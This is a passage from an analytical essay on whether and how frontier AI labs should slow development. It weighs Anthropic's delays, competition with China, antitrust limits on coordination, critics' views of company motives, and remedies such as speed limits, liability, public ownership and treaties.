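| Employees' statement, July | No, it asks for tools to do so | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | No | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own promise | Some secrecy and staff time |
| White House accord, September | No | Six companies, voluntarily | The cost of audits |
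| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Slightly | Anthropic | Two weeks' use of its best model in research |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Yes, once | Anthropic | At least six weeks of its lead |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Yes | Frontier companies, if Congress passes it | Months of research with an older model |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | Yes | Labs that agree to them | Any progress beyond the limit |

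The labs readily accepted the measures that cost little to adopt alone. The large limits on speed all remain proposals.

### Whether China was the obstacle

Amodei's estimates of the gaps between competitors help distinguish rivalry between companies from rivalry between states. He wrote in September that democracies could slow down by as much as American companies led China, but that slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In November he put that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Anthropic's six-week delay takes up at most a quarter of that lead.

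By Amodei's figures, competition with China did not prevent Anthropic from delaying its next model by three months instead of six weeks. Competition with OpenAI and Google better explains the shorter delay, because a three-month delay could erase Anthropic's whole lead over them.

China matters more to the larger slowdown that Amodei hoped for. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. Two years is well beyond the American lead, so even if all the American companies agreed to slow down, they would need China's cooperation. The lead might shrink more slowly than Amodei fears, though, because Chinese labs save time by learning from American labs and would have less to learn if the American labs slowed down.

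The leaders' own opinions about how much to slow down partly explain what stopped them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects AI to cure most major diseases, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone with these beliefs would probably choose a moderate slowdown even with no competitors or shareholders.

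### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to agree among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three labs agreed to release a better model only once a year, a prosecutor could call them a cartel withholding better products from customers.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

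Judges are more tolerant of joint research and technical standards. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, qualifying projects of this kind fall under the "rule of reason", which means a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The labs therefore take less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on how long to wait before building the next one. This may be one reason the accord covers audits but not speed, though Trump's opposition to a slowdown would also explain that. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's promise of regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

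Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, so it can't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60. It also doesn't stop companies from jointly asking Congress for a rule that binds them all. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had answered Sacks's dare by agreeing on a pace, they would have taken a legal risk. Even if the government promised not to prosecute, customers could sue for three times their losses. Congress could remove that risk by passing an exemption or setting the limit itself.

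### Whose interests the proposals serve

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says about the dangers but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and Anthropic already ran the tests he wanted governments to require. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

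Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will sooner or later apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders pay evaluators as much as employees earn, the evaluators will depend on the company's success. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed.

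The point about pay is strong, and it also applies to the accord's auditors. Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, has fit the facts less well since November, when Amodei proposed letting government testers block a company's training runs. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less than Amodei, passed the test of delaying a share sale when he put off OpenAI's listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. Either Karpf has misjudged Altman, or delaying a share sale is a poor test of sincerity.

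Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more specific. Audits and safety reports cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic, so strict rules can protect the leading companies from newcomers. But Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for exempting smaller ones. A company seeking protection would probably also want Congress to override stricter state laws and limit the company's liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes both.

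Even so, a speed limit would benefit whoever is ahead. If every lab waits equally long, they finish in the same order. The rules would not apply to a newcomer while it was small, but would start to apply just as it became a threat to the leaders. Anthropic would gain from this whether or not Amodei intends it.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the claim that the companies invented the danger to impress customers or capture regulators. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. Amodei debated the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

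Alexander also recounts, from a *New Yorker* article, that Amodei hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race, and recalled that Brockman kept coming back to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei's second step in 2026 was much like Hedley's coalition.

This is convincing evidence that the fear came before the companies. It doesn't answer Karpf, who already grants that Amodei is sincere, because sincere people can still prefer rules that suit their employer. It helps the critics of capital more than Alexander's title suggests. We could learn nothing about the pressure on the leaders from their failure to slow down if they were lying about wanting to, but if they meant it, something other than a lack of concern held them back.

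Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei says that leading makes the race to the top work better, but admits that it also speeds up the whole field. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works to some extent from behind, so Mowshowitz thinks the benefit of being first doesn't justify speeding up the field. The race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to be a respected competitor, but its commercial interests give it a stronger reason to be first.

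### Matching remedies to causes

People who disagree about what drives the race should want different remedies, because each one removes some pressures and leaves others.

| Remedy | Pressure it would remove | Pressure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A speed limit on every American lab | Fear that an American rival will not slow down | The profit motive and foreign competitors |
| Liability for harm | Some of the profit from carelessness | The reward for being first |
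| Fewer firms | Much of the contest between labs | The profit motive and foreign competitors |
| Full sharing of research | The advantage of a private discovery | Foreign competitors and misuse |
| Public ownership of all the labs in a country | Investors and commercial competition | Rivalry between governments |
| A treaty | Fear that a foreign rival will not slow down | Competition between companies at home |

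A speed limit suits people who blame the race on competition between companies, and it works much better if it covers every lab. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its capability research to 10% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three labs do, it falls to 52%. With a limit of 5%, it falls to 65% if one lab complies and 40% if all three do. But a lab that secretly broke the limit would gain an advantage, so inspectors would need real access and the power to impose penalties.

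Liability discourages carelessness more than speed. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every safety law. A lab that follows the usual precautions might pay nothing under this rule, although the danger may come from the pace of the whole industry. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it isn't enough by itself.

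Reducing the number of firms has a large effect in Gan's model. Each lab devotes 95% of its compute, the maximum, to capability research when there are four or five labs, 50% when there are three, and 11% when there are two. By the same formula, a single lab would choose the pace that is best for the whole industry, because it would have no rivals to beat and would bear all the losses itself. But a monopolist could also charge far more for AI that replaces workers, so a monopoly would give one company the fortune that worries critics of capital. New companies would want a share of that fortune, and investors would back them unless the government kept them out.

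In the model, full sharing of research also slows the labs. This option suits someone who blames commercial secrecy for the race and worries little about foreign rivals or criminals.

If investors are the main cause of the race, public ownership is the obvious remedy. Taking over one lab would leave the others racing, so a government would have to take over all of them or combine them in a single project. Investors would then have no say, but officials could still want to beat China, as the Soviet and American officials who built atomic bombs wanted to beat each other. In September 2026, a nationalised American project would have been under a president who had just refused to slow down. A project shared between countries would avoid this problem, if they trusted one another enough to join.

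People who blame the race on rivalry between governments see a treaty as the remedy. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He argues that each side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction without removing either side's deterrent. But a limit on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't detect algorithms.

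A treaty would not stop OpenAI and Google from competing unless the American government also restrained them at home. A treaty would make that restraint easier politically, since fear of China is the administration's main argument against a slowdown. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other, but this would not slow either side down.
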